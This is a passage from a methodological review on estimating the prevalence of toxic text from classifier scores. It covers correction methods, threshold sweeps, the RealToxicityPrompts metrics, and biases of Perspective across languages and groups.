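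Working backwards through the formula shows that the judges flagged only about 9% of DeepSeek's answers and 31% of GigaChat's. The intervals include uncertainty about the judges' error rates, because Einwiller and colleagues resampled both the human-labelled answers and the models' answers. But they reported a single pair of error rates for the panel. If the judges miss a larger share of the authoritarian answers from a model that writes cautiously, the corrected estimate for that model will be too low, and its interval will not account for the error.

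For replies to realistic prompts, they used a different judge, with a true positive rate of 0.58 and a false positive rate that rounded to 0.00. The estimates were much lower, at most 7.7%, and the intervals were narrower in absolute terms, but they may be too narrow. Only 80 of the 296 labelled replies came from the pool that an earlier judge had called non-authoritarian, although most replies in practice are of that kind. They trained the new judge on 80% of the labelled replies, which would leave about 16 of those 80 for testing. Even if the judge made no mistakes on those 16, its error rate on such replies could still be as high as 17%. Bootstrapping doesn't account for this uncertainty, because resampling a sample with no false positives can't produce any.

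### Using all the scores

An adjusted count reduces every score to flagged or not flagged. Wu and Resnick object that this ignores how far above the threshold a text scores. If a new corpus has more texts just above the threshold and fewer near 1, the flagged rate can stay the same while the prevalence falls.

Several methods avoid choosing a single threshold:

- Summing recalibrated probabilities. The researcher adds up the probabilities, as Vidgen and colleagues did for the election tweets, and divides by the number of texts.
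- The mixture model. From labelled texts, the researcher estimates how the scores of toxic texts are distributed, and likewise for harmless texts. A program then mixes the two distributions in different proportions and keeps the proportion that best reproduces the scores in the new corpus.
- Median sweep. The researcher computes an adjusted count at every threshold and takes the median. It has worked well on some datasets, though Wu and Resnick note that it has no theoretical justification.

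Kloos (2023) developed Continuous Sweep, a successor to median sweep whose bias and variance can be worked out mathematically. These results also determine which thresholds to include. Continuous Sweep did better than median sweep in three simulation studies but performed about the same on a real dataset.

The methods differ most in what they assume when a researcher takes labels from one corpus and applies them to another:

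| Method | What must be the same in both corpora |
|---|---|
| Adjusted count | The true and false positive rates at the chosen threshold |
| Mixture model, median sweep | The distribution of scores among toxic texts, and among harmless texts |
| Summing recalibrated probabilities | The share of texts at each score that are toxic |

These assumptions can give very different answers from the same data. Suppose a researcher labels texts from the invented corpus with 2% prevalence, where the lower threshold flags 6.7% of texts, and finds that 27% of flagged texts and 0.2% of unflagged ones are toxic. The next month, the same threshold flags 5.85%. If the error rates have not changed, the adjusted count is (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 1%, so toxicity has halved. If instead flagged and unflagged texts are still toxic as often as before, the prevalence is 0.0585 × 0.27 + 0.9415 × 0.002, or about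 1.8%, and toxicity has hardly changed.

Summing recalibrated probabilities tends to understate changes in prevalence, and its estimates cannot fall outside the range of the calibration curve. If the curve runs from 20% to 60%, the estimated prevalence cannot exceed 60%, even if every text in the corpus is toxic. Methods that assume stable score distributions magnify changes in the scores and can produce estimates of 0% or 100% when the assumption is wrong.

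### What Wu and Resnick found

Wu and Resnick built their Calibrate-Extrapolate framework around this choice. In the calibration phase, a researcher labels texts from a base corpus and estimates how scores relate to labels. In the extrapolation phase, the researcher scores a new corpus without labelling any of it, assumes that some property of the base corpus still holds, and uses it to estimate the prevalence of toxicity in the new corpus.

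They tested the framework on simulated data, where they knew the true answers. Each simulation had a base corpus and a target corpus of 20,000 items. They labelled up to 200 items from each tenth of the scale in the base corpus and repeated the process 1,000 times. In one kind of simulation, the score distributions within each class stayed the same and the prevalence changed. In the other, the calibration curve stayed the same and the overall distribution of scores changed. They ran both kinds with a strong classifier and with a weak one.

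Within the base corpus, summing recalibrated probabilities worked in every case. With a true prevalence of 20%, it gave 20.4% with the strong classifier and 19.7% with the weak one. Adding up the raw scores gave 39.7% and 35.4%. The difficulties began in the target corpus:

| What stayed the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Mixture model | Summed probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
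| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Both classifiers gave accurate estimates when the assumption was right, but when it was wrong, the strong classifier was off by a few points and the weak one's estimates were meaningless. Since researchers rarely know which assumption is right, a better classifier is useful mostly because it limits the error from choosing the wrong one. The classes in these simulations were also far more common than toxicity usually is, so the size of the errors may differ for toxicity.

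For the real application, they used their labelled comments from August 2021 to estimate the prevalence of toxicity on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube for each week of 2022. For each of 15,564 news stories, they took the same number of comments from each platform. Otherwise, a platform where controversial stories attract more comments would have looked more toxic even if people there wrote no differently about any given story.

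The sampling errors were fairly small, but the two assumptions led to much larger differences. In late 2022, Twitter was less toxic than Reddit if the score distributions had stayed the same, but more toxic if the calibration curve had. A confidence interval that reflects only sampling error would not have included the uncertainty about which assumption was right.

Wu and Resnick suggest two ways to find out which assumption is better. A researcher can repeat the analysis with a different classifier and prefer the method whose estimates agree, or label a second sample from one of the later corpora and see directly what has changed.

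Perspective's scores dropped in May 2022. People's behaviour is unlikely to have changed at the same moment, so the drop gave Wu and Resnick something close to the two-classifier test. The mixture model's estimates fell sharply at that point, while summing recalibrated probabilities gave similar results before and after. Wu and Resnick take this as one reason to prefer the stable calibration curve for toxicity. The evidence is suggestive, but labelling a second sample is a stronger check, because a method that understates change will also tend to produce similar estimates from different classifiers. For example, repeating the August 2021 estimate every week would have given identical results before and after the drop.

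### Which method is most accurate

Igiraneza and colleagues compared their method, Precise Quantifier, with eleven others, including the adjusted count and median sweep. Precise Quantifier groups texts into bins by score, estimates how each class (here, toxic and harmless) is spread across the bins, and uses Bayesian statistics to calculate an interval of plausible prevalences. Its intervals were narrower than those of the other methods and still contained the true value often enough, provided that the classifier was good (an AUC of at least 0.86) and the labelled sample was more than half as large as the corpus. Toxicity studies rarely meet the second condition, since they may have 1,000 labels for millions of texts.

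The closest competitor to Precise Quantifier starts with a guess at the prevalence, uses it to recalculate each text's probability of being toxic, takes the average probability as the new guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. For Perspective, the recalculation would use the half-toxic formula, with the prevalence estimated from the data. This method often had smaller errors than Precise Quantifier, but it needs well-calibrated probabilities to start with.

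They also distorted the scores of simulated items without changing their order. Methods that divided the scale into bins of equal width became less accurate. Median sweep did not lose accuracy, and neither did Precise Quantifier when its bins held equal numbers of labelled items. Raw toxicity scores are often badly calibrated, which is a good reason to use methods that depend only on the order of the scores.

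The comparison is less informative about toxicity in other respects. It used simulated data, HIV antibody resistance, reviews and datasets from a prevalence-estimation competition. Except in the competition data, the prevalence in the test samples ranged from 0% to 100% in equal steps, so only about one in nine samples had a prevalence of 10% or less. Igiraneza and colleagues created these samples by choosing how many positive and negative items to draw. This keeps the score distribution within each class the same, whereas it may differ between real forums or months. Wu and Resnick consider this kind of sampling less realistic for social media research because it is difficult to get a true label for every item.

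### Combining a random sample with the scores

Researchers can avoid assumptions about change between corpora by labelling a random sample of the corpus they want to describe. Wu and Resnick think a ready-made classifier is of limited use for a single corpus. If toxic and harmless texts are about equally common, they recommend labelling a random sample and reporting the share labelled toxic. If toxic texts are rare, they recommend using the scores to choose which texts to label, then summing recalibrated probabilities.

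Prediction-powered inference is another way to get more out of a random sample. It starts with the human labels and uses the classifier to correct for an unlucky draw. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) gives the general formula, which for prevalence amounts to

estimate = toxic share of the sample + λ × (classifier's average on the rest of the corpus − its average on the sample)

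The classifier's output can be a score or a flag (counted as 0 or 1). The parameter λ sets the weight of this output in the estimate, and when λ = 0 the output has no effect.

Suppose people label 1,000 random texts and call 23 of them toxic. The lower threshold flags 7.0% of the sample but 6.7% of the rest of the corpus, so the sample probably has a slightly higher share of toxic texts than the corpus does. With λ = 0.27, the estimate is 2.3% + 0.27 × (6.7% − 7.0%), or 2.2%.

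For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the classifier is biased, because the bias affects both averages equally and cancels out. The choice of λ still greatly affects precision. In this example the best value is about 0.27, while setting λ to 1 would make the interval nearly 60% wider than using the human labels alone, because the classifier's many false positives would add more noise than information. With a suitable λ, using the classifier is guaranteed not to reduce precision in large samples.

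*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for how much labelling this saves. The number of labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the share of the variation in the human labels that the classifier's output explains. In the invented corpus, R² is about 0.23 for flags at the lower threshold and 0.33 at the higher one, so a researcher using the higher threshold would need about a third fewer labels. The saving is worthwhile because the classifier costs little to run, but the researcher would still need most of the labels.

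*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the method, compared it with using the human labels alone and with treating the predictions as correct. In every application, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists disease prevalence and human ratings of toxicity among the method's uses. The method mainly requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the corpus, or to have weights that make them representative. Using labels from last year's corpus or another platform would reintroduce the assumptions the method is meant to avoid.

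### When errors differ between groups

Many studies then use the flags in a regression, a statistical model of how one variable changes with others. A researcher might ask whether members of one group receive more toxic replies, or whether toxic comments get more likes. Errors in the flags can make the regression show relationships that do not exist.

Suppose 2% of comments are toxic in each of two groups and the true positive rate is 0.90 in both. The false positive rate is 0.05 in group A and 0.10 in group B, perhaps because group B's members use words that the classifier associates with abuse. The classifier would then flag 6.7% of comments in group A and 11.6% in group B, and a regression on those flags would wrongly estimate that group B is more toxic by 4.9 percentage points. More data would narrow the confidence interval around that estimate but would not remove the error.

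Correcting both groups with the same average error rates widens the gap between them. With a false positive rate of 0.075 for both, the adjusted estimates are −1% and 5%, a gap of almost 6 points. The researcher has to measure the error rates separately for each group.

In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) used Perspective to score 448,000 news-site comments that already had human toxicity labels. Its classifications matched the human labels well, with an accuracy of 92% and an F1 of 0.79. But it was more likely to wrongly call a comment toxic if the comment mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity, although the correlation was weak (0.12).

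This was enough to change the results of two regressions. The first predicted toxicity from the number of likes and whether the writer disclosed an identity. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with the human labels. The second predicted identity disclosure from toxicity and likes, and using Perspective's labels obscured a direct relationship between likes and disclosure.

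Classification errors can exaggerate a relationship as well as weaken it, so an effect found despite them is not necessarily real, though researchers often assume it is. In a simple linear regression with one predictor, random errors can only weaken the relationship. With several predictors, or in a logistic regression, even random errors can exaggerate it. Errors that depend on another variable in the model can bias the result in any direction. In one of TeBlunthuis and colleagues' simulations, ignoring such errors reversed the sign of the effect.

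They also reviewed 48 studies that used automatic text classifiers. Most (85%) reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one used a method to correct its results. Readers can tell from an F1 of 0.79 that a classifier makes mistakes, but not whether those mistakes explain the finding.

Their own correction uses a human-labelled sample to model how the classifier's output depends on the true label and on the other variables in the regression. For texts without a human label, it weights both possible labels, toxic and not toxic, by how likely each is. They compared this with three other corrections in four simulated situations, using classifiers with an accuracy of only 72% to 74% and between 100 and 400 human labels. Only their correction gave consistent estimates (ones that approach the true value as the data grow) in all four. But it requires the researcher to model the errors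 correctly, and it treats the human labels as error-free, which is hard to defend for toxicity.

TeBlunthuis and colleagues therefore recommend running the regression on the human-labelled texts alone before using a classifier. If that answers the question, the study does not need the classifier. If the sample is too small to give a clear answer, researchers can use the same labels to check whether the classifier's errors differ between groups, and then to correct for them.

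## Testing whether a result depends on the threshold

Researchers without human labels cannot correct a flagged rate, but they can still test whether a conclusion depends on the threshold. In a threshold sweep, they repeat the analysis at many thresholds and check whether the result changes. A sweep needs only the raw scores, so nobody has to score the texts again.

### Comparing two models at every threshold

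Suppose that two language models each produce 1,000 outputs, with these invented results:

| | Outputs scoring 0.5 or higher | Outputs scoring 0.8 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 10 |
| Model B | 60 | 30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, model A looks more toxic, with 10% of its outputs flagged against 6% of model B's. At 0.8, the order reverses, with 1% flagged for A and 3% for B. Either gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the outputs are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for the first gap and 0.8 to 3.2 for the second. A study that used only one of these thresholds would report a clear difference between the models, but which model looked more toxic would depend on the threshold it used.

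For a full sweep, we compute each model's flagged rate at every threshold from 0 to 1, perhaps in steps of 0.01, and draw one curve per model. Both curves start at 100% and fall as the threshold rises. In this example they cross between 0.5 and 0.8. Confidence bands around the curves help readers tell a real crossing from noise. If the finding is another quantity, such as a regression coefficient, we plot that against the threshold instead.

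The sweep should cover every threshold that someone could reasonably defend, which may be a wider range than the usual 0.5 to 0.9. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), a study of hostility among fans of romance video games, chose the Perspective thresholds with the best F1 on labelled posts, which were 0.28 for the Chinese platform Weibo and 0.20 for Reddit. A difference that appears only near the top of the scale may come from the classifier rather than the texts, because classifier scores can bunch up near their upper limit, as *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns.

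*BEAVER* includes a small sweep of this kind. It counts how many of 318 prompts are risky for a language model, meaning that the model is too likely to continue them with text that Detoxify scores above the threshold:

| Detoxify threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 251 | 246 | 242 | 227 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 245 | 241 | 238 | 230 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243 | 232 | 226 | 201 |

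Gemma has more risky prompts than Qwen at the first three thresholds and fewer at 0.8, but the two never differ by more than six prompts, so the sweep doesn't support ranking one above the other. Llama has the fewest risky prompts at every threshold. The sweep does support the broad risk categories, because each model stays in the same one throughout.

### When no threshold can reverse the order

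Let S_A(t) be the share of model A's outputs that score at or above t, and S_B(t) the same share for model B. No threshold can make A look less toxic than B if

S_A(t) ≥ S_B(t) for every t from 0 to 1

Statisticians call this condition first-order stochastic dominance. If the models have equal numbers of outputs, you can check it by sorting each model's scores from highest to lowest and comparing them in pairs. A's score must be at least as high as B's in every pair. The invented models fail at the 30th pair, where B's score is at least 0.8 and A's is lower.

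If A's sweep curve is never below B's, A's mean score is also at least as high as B's, because a model's mean score equals the area under its sweep curve. This remains true after any conversion that keeps the scores in order, including recalibration, as long as one calibration curve is right for both models. However, a model with the higher mean can still have the lower flagged rate at some thresholds.

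Real curves often cross slightly because of noise. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures how badly a pair of models breaks the condition. Its violation ratio is 0 if the first model dominates, 1 if the second does, and in between if the curves cross. The paper ranks each model by its average ratio against all the others.

The method was tested on five open models, with about 20,000 prompts and ten continuations per prompt, using a combination of six Perspective scores. MPT 30B ranked as the least toxic, followed by Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B. Scoring each continuation together with its prompt moved Falcon 40B from fourth place to second, so the choice of text to score can change a ranking even without a threshold. The method also ranks models whose curves cross, so a higher-ranked model does not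 necessarily do better at every threshold.

### How RealToxicityPrompts counts toxic outputs

Much of the research on toxic language models uses the two metrics that *RealToxicityPrompts* introduced in 2020. The dataset contains 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web. A model writes 25 short continuations of each, and Perspective scores them. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

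Toxicity probability turns small differences between models into large ones. If each continuation has a probability p of reaching the threshold, and the continuations are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 does so is

1 − (1 − p)^25

The number of continuations makes a great difference:

| Rate per continuation | At least one of 3 | At least one of 5 | At least one of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
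| 1% | 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 2% | 6% | 10% | 40% |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 99.6% |

If 1% of a model's continuations exceed the threshold, the chance that at least one of 25 does is about 22%. If 2% exceed it, the chance is about 40%. Models with rates of 20% and 40% are hard to distinguish on this metric, because both get close to 100%.

False positives grow in the same way. If a model never wrote anything toxic but the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of its continuations, its toxicity probability would be 22%. A modest change in the threshold can therefore change the metric a lot, because it changes the false positive rate.

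The formula also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to lead to toxic text. Suppose instead that 4% of prompts produce a toxic continuation half the time and the rest never do. The average rate per continuation is still 2%, but the toxicity probability is about 4%, not 40%. Toxicity probability therefore depends on how toxic outputs are spread across prompts as well as how common they are. The toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, is easier to interpret. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports it alongside the two older metrics.

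Expected maximum toxicity needs no threshold, but it also depends on the number of outputs, since generating more tends to raise the maximum. When GPT-2 wrote without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. Results from two studies are comparable on this metric only if both generated the same number of outputs.

The 2020 results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are obsolete and Perspective has changed. In those results, GPT-3 had a toxicity probability of 0.50 on non-toxic prompts and 0.87 on toxic ones. After the changes to Perspective, Pozzobon and colleagues found 49% fewer toxic prompts in the same dataset.

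### The 0.5 convention in 2026

Later work still uses the threshold of 0.5. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote toxic training text and tested models fine-tuned on the result. They kept the 25 continuations and the threshold but used different prompts, and scored the continuations with Detoxify instead of Perspective. The toxicity probability of GPT2-XL fell from 0.42 to 0.18. If toxicity were spread evenly over the prompts, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen from about 2.2% to 0.8%. That is a large relative improvement, but in absolute terms it is much smaller than the 24-point fall in toxicity probability. Detoxify had also helped to select the rewritten training text, so its scores were not an independent measure of the improvement.

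*When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) applied the threshold to people's comments instead. It scored 10,845 Reddit comments with Perspective, flagged those above 0.5 because earlier work had done so, and recorded which threads had at least one flagged comment. Long threads have more chances to contain one, just as 25 continuations have more chances than three. The study also counted the flagged comments in each thread, which helps to separate hostile threads from long ones.

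*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) justifies a threshold of 0.5 on the grounds that it agrees with human raters 88% of the time. That figure comes from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which reports it for 100 web documents written by people. For 100 texts generated by GPT-2, agreement was 80%, which is the more relevant figure for a study of language models.

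Their method, TIDE, slightly alters the numerical form in which a model receives a prompt until the continuation scores below 0.5, and then stops. They compared it with other methods on 1,199 difficult prompts, with three continuations per prompt. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Large:

| Method | Mean score | Average of the highest score | Prompts with a score above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
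| No detoxification | 0.495 | 0.591 | 63.9% |
| RAD (medium strength) | 0.122 | 0.159 | 6.6% |
| DeStein | 0.087 | 0.116 | 6.2% |
| TIDE | 0.122 | 0.156 | 0.3% |

By the threshold metric, TIDE is about twenty times better than DeStein, but DeStein has the lower averages. If TIDE had the lower flagged rate at every threshold, its average highest score would be lower too, so the two methods' curves of flagged rate against threshold must cross. They must cross below 0.5, because so few of TIDE's continuations score higher than that. A researcher who used some lower threshold would have ranked DeStein first. RAD and TIDE have the same mean score, yet at 0.5 RAD has 22 times as many failures.

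TIDE does so well at 0.5 partly because it stops optimising there. Saglam and Kalogerias chose this stopping point to save computation and say that the method could push scores lower. TIDE may still be the better method overall, since DeStein's text was noticeably less fluent. Saglam and Kalogerias also used Detoxify to score text that TIDE had optimised with Perspective, and TIDE again had lower toxicity than its rivals at similar fluency. But when a method optimises towards a particular threshold, its flagged rate at that threshold is a poor basis for comparison, and its results at other thresholds are more informative.

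### Reddit posts that attract toxic comments

Seckin and colleagues wanted to know whether the posts that attract toxic comments are toxic themselves. They studied 1.44 million Reddit posts, each with five to ten comments, and counted a text as toxic if its OpenAI moderation score was above 0.5. About 8% of posts and 12% of comments were toxic. They counted a post as attracting toxicity if it had at least one toxic comment, and 53% of posts did. Only 6% of posts were toxic and also attracted toxicity.

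The 53% also comes from a rule that needs only one hit, because it counts every post with at least one toxic comment. With 12% of comments toxic and about nine comments per post, roughly two-thirds of posts would have one if toxic comments were scattered at random. The actual share is lower because toxic comments cluster under certain posts.

In an appendix, Seckin and colleagues tested whether the result depended on the threshold. They changed the definition so that a post attracted toxicity if the average score of its comments reached a threshold, and they varied that threshold. They kept the threshold for the post itself the same.

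| Threshold for the average comment score | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attracts toxicity but is not toxic | 27% | 8% | 7% | 3% |
| Attracts toxicity and is toxic | 5% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Toxic but does not attract toxicity | 3% | 6% | 6% | 7% |

The share of posts that attract toxicity without being toxic falls from 27% to 3% as the threshold rises, so no single figure is very informative. The threshold also affects how this group compares with toxic posts that do not attract toxicity. At thresholds of 0.2 to 0.4 the first group is larger, but at 0.5 the second is more than twice as large.

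At every threshold in the sweep, most of the posts that attract toxic comments are not toxic themselves. The share is 84% at a threshold of 0.2 (27 out of 32) and about 75% at 0.5 (3 out of 4, from rounded figures). This supports Seckin and colleagues' main argument that filtering out toxic posts is not the same as finding posts that will have civil discussions. A stricter test would also vary the threshold for the posts, because a lower one would classify more of them as toxic.

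A post's own toxicity score was only weakly correlated with the average score of its comments (rank correlation 0.26), which points to the same conclusion. Using the share of toxic comments instead of the average made little difference, since the two measures were closely correlated (0.92).

### Seven classifiers at two settings

A sweep with one classifier cannot show whether another would give the same result. In October 2026, Yue and Vance compared seven classifiers on 1.25 million news comments that crowd-workers had labelled. They ran each classifier twice, first at its usual threshold and then at the threshold where it flagged 7.6% of comments, the share that the crowd-workers had labelled toxic.

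They used the flags to measure three patterns. The first two were how many percentage points the toxic share changed each time the number of comments doubled, measured once for comments under an article and once for comments in a single reply thread. The third was how likely replies to toxic comments were to be toxic, divided by the same likelihood for replies to non-toxic comments.

| | Crowd labels | Usual thresholds | Matched flagged rate |
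|---|---|---|---|
| Change per doubling, articles | +0.32 | +0.15 to +1.58 | +0.22 to +0.36 |
| Change per doubling, threads | +0.15 | −0.05 to +0.35 | −0.20 to +0.22 |
| Toxic replies to toxic comments | 2.39 times | 1.72 to 3.44 times | 2.47 to 2.85 times |

Articles with more comments had a higher toxic share in all 14 settings, but the size of the increase varied about tenfold. The smallest and largest increases came from Detoxify and IMSYPP, the classifiers that Avalle and colleagues had used to check their own results. At a threshold of 0.6, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments, and the toxic share rose by 0.15 percentage points with each doubling of the number of comments. IMSYPP, which assigns each comment to its most likely category, flagged 37.3%, and the share rose by 1.58 points. When both classifiers flagged 7.6% of comments, the increases were 0.32 and 0.34 points, so nearly all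 of the tenfold difference came from how many comments each one flagged.

The finding that toxic comments receive more toxic replies also held in every setting, although 12 of the 14 settings overestimated the effect. The crowd's labels also depend on a threshold, which is the share of raters who had to call a comment toxic. When Yue and Vance raised it from 0.3 to 0.8, the ratio rose from 1.96 to 3.72. Some of the disagreement between classifiers may therefore come from stricter or looser definitions of toxicity.

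The pattern for reply threads was less robust, and its direction held in 12 of 14 settings. Matching the flagged rate did not always help. With IMSYPP, it turned an increase of 0.35 points into a decrease of 0.20. Classifiers with the same flagged rate can still flag different comments.

Researchers without human labels can still match classifiers by setting their thresholds so that each flags the same share of comments, and can repeat this at several rates, such as 2%, 5% and 10%. Each threshold has to be set across the whole corpus. Setting a separate threshold for each forum, so that 5% of comments were flagged on both, would erase the difference between the forums that the study was supposed to measure.

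Yue and Vance also found a false result that persisted across a sweep of thresholds. They asked two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku and Claude Sonnet, to rate comments from 0 to 100, and measured how toxicity changed with each level of reply. Toxicity fell slightly according to the crowd's labels. The trend in the models' ratings was higher than the crowd's by 0.21 to 1.22 percentage points per level at every flagged rate from 2% to 30%.

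The models treated the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. When simply asked whether comments were toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of harmless comments without the word and 51% of harmless comments that used it or a related form, such as "your", at least four times. Deeper replies address other people more often, so the models flagged too many of these replies at every threshold. A sweep can show that a finding does not depend on the threshold, but detecting this kind of error requires human labels or a classifier that makes different mistakes.

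### What a mean score avoids and what it hides

Reporting the mean score removes the need for a threshold and keeps the differences between scores that a threshold discards. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (2026), which compares Truth Social with conservative forums on Reddit, reports continuous Perspective scores because its aim is to measure relative differences between platforms and topics, not absolute levels of toxicity. That is a sensible reason to avoid a threshold, but the comparison still requires the classifier to score text from both platforms in the same way.

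The drawback is that most texts have low scores, and together they can outweigh the few that anyone would call toxic. In the example with two models, suppose that outputs below 0.5 average 0.10, those from 0.5 to 0.8 average 0.6, and the rest average 0.9. Model A then has a mean of 0.153 and model B a mean of 0.139. If B's low-scoring outputs averaged 0.12 instead of 0.10, its mean would be 0.158 and the order would reverse. B would then look worse only because its harmless outputs scored slightly higher, perhaps as a result of being about politics when A's are about cooking.

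Averaging recalibrated probabilities is better than averaging raw scores, but two very different distributions can still have the same mean. The full curve shows whether a higher mean comes from many slightly higher scores or from a few very high ones.

### Choosing the threshold after seeing the results

A sweep produces many results, and a researcher may be tempted to report the most striking one. Suppose two groups do not really differ, and a researcher tests for a difference at five thresholds, with a 5% chance of a false positive each time. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. Because the tests use the same texts, they are not independent, and the true chance is lower but still above 5%.

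*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* shows how a result can depend on the threshold. It compared the highest scores of several language models at five thresholds set by rank, so 0.97 meant the top 3% of scores. One pair of models passed all the tests for a difference at 0.97, with confidence intervals that did not overlap, but no pair passed them all at any of the other four thresholds. The estimates varied so much between thresholds that this apparent difference was within the noise. A paper that used only 0.97 would have had a publishable finding, and its readers could not have seen that the other four thresholds did not support it.

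Small groups increase the temptation to choose a threshold for the result it gives, because the result can change with each threshold, as it did for the handful of abusive tweets sent to Ivan Lewis. A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the main threshold before looking at the outcome, either with labelled texts or by following a stated rule, and then showing the results at every threshold tested next to the main result. It is legitimate to choose a threshold because it gives the best F1 on labelled texts, but not because it gives the largest difference between the groups, even if it is the familiar 0.7.

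## Using one threshold across languages, versions and classifiers

A threshold sweep tries many thresholds but applies each one to every text. That makes sense only if a given score corresponds to the same level of toxicity in everything being compared. If German comments score higher than equally rude English ones, a threshold of 0.7 is stricter for German speakers, and so is every other threshold in the sweep. The same can happen between social groups, between two versions of one classifier, and between a classifier and its replacement.

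### How to check whether a threshold sets the same standard

For this check, a researcher needs human labels from each language, platform, group or period that the study compares. The researcher can then compare the true and false positive rates at the threshold, or fit a recalibration curve to each set of labels and compare the probabilities that correspond to the same score.

The two comparisons can give different results because precision depends on prevalence as well as on the error rates. Suppose a threshold flags 60% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones in both English and German, but 10% of English comments are toxic and only 2% of German ones. Then 77% of the flagged English comments are toxic, compared with 38% of the flagged German ones. Researchers need the error rates to correct flagged rates, but a moderator weighing the harm of each deletion needs the curves, because the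 cost rule applies to probabilities.

Small samples will miss differences that matter. If the false positive rate is 5% in one slice and 10% in the other, 100 harmless texts from each give a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to 12 percentage points. With 500 from each, the interval is about 2 to 8 points. The annotators also have to apply the same standard in every slice. If the German annotators are more tolerant than the English ones, the classifier will look too strict in German. Having bilingual annotators label a set of texts in both languages would help detect this.

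### German and English

Nogara and colleagues compared Perspective's scores for German with its scores for other languages. They used 2.7 million random tweets from 11 European countries, another 2.7 million tweets in German and Italian about COVID-19 vaccines, and the summaries of 12,279 Wikipedia articles that exist in both German and English.

The German texts scored higher in all three comparisons. Tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a median score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for the other countries. Among the vaccine tweets, the medians were 0.132 for German and 0.026 for Italian. Greater rudeness among German speakers would hardly explain the higher scores for encyclopedia articles, though it might explain those for vaccine tweets.

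To hold the content constant, they translated the German vaccine tweets into English with Argos Translate, an open-source program, and scored the translations. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Machine translation can tone a tweet down by losing its slang or swear words, so they ran two checks. Italian tweets scored about the same after translation into English. They also translated 10,000 Italian tweets into both German and English and reported a similar gap, with the English versions scoring lower, but gave no figures.

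Nogara and colleagues then used 10,000 German tweets and their English translations to simulate a moderator who removes every tweet scoring above a threshold. At 0.7, the moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German. Across all thresholds tested, the median increase was 430% for tweets and 410% for users, who were scored by the average of their tweets. The paper summarises this as four times more tweets and users, although increases of 430% and 410% mean more than five times as many.

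They also conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets, because a tweet's German score correlated at 0.9 with the gap between its German and English scores. This is weak evidence, because the gap is calculated from the German score and most of the English scores were close to zero. The German score and the gap would therefore correlate strongly whatever caused the gap.

Also, more than 10% of the scores from German-speaking countries fell on just ten values, each repeated to eight decimal places. Other languages had no such spikes, and the team found no words or characters that explained the German ones. If one of these values lies close to a threshold, moving the threshold very slightly could flag or release a large batch of tweets.

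No one labelled the tweets, so the study does not give error rates. It shows that a threshold of 0.7 is much stricter in German than in English, but not in which language it works better. A researcher could choose the German threshold that removes as many tweets as 0.7 does in the English translations. That match would depend on how well the translations preserve rudeness, so labelled German tweets would be a better basis for the choice.

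The result matters most for studies that compare countries. Nogara and colleagues cite Hoseini and colleagues, who found that Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic in German and Portuguese than in English. The classifier could have caused the difference between German and English. Comparing German texts only with each other is safer, though the absolute toxicity rates may still be too high.

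In other languages, scores can instead be too low. Hartmann and colleagues, in their survey of research on Perspective, cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Any of the usual thresholds would flag only the English insult.

### Groups and dialects

The differences also occur within English. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services: Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google's text moderation. They ran the services on four English datasets with human labels for hate speech, each half hateful and half not. These are the results for Perspective:

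| Dataset | Type of text | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate, partly machine-written | 25% | 1% | 0.83 |
| Civil Comments | Long reader comments | 79% | 3% | 0.97 |
| HateXplain | Short, explicit posts | 79% | 42% | 0.70 |
| SBIC | Implicit hate and stereotypes | 45% | 22% | 0.74 |

The same service missed three-quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen and flagged two-fifths of the harmless ones in HateXplain. The labels partly explain these errors, since a crude insult can be toxic without being hate speech. Two of the auditors read a sample of Perspective's false positives and judged 13% of them to be hateful after all.

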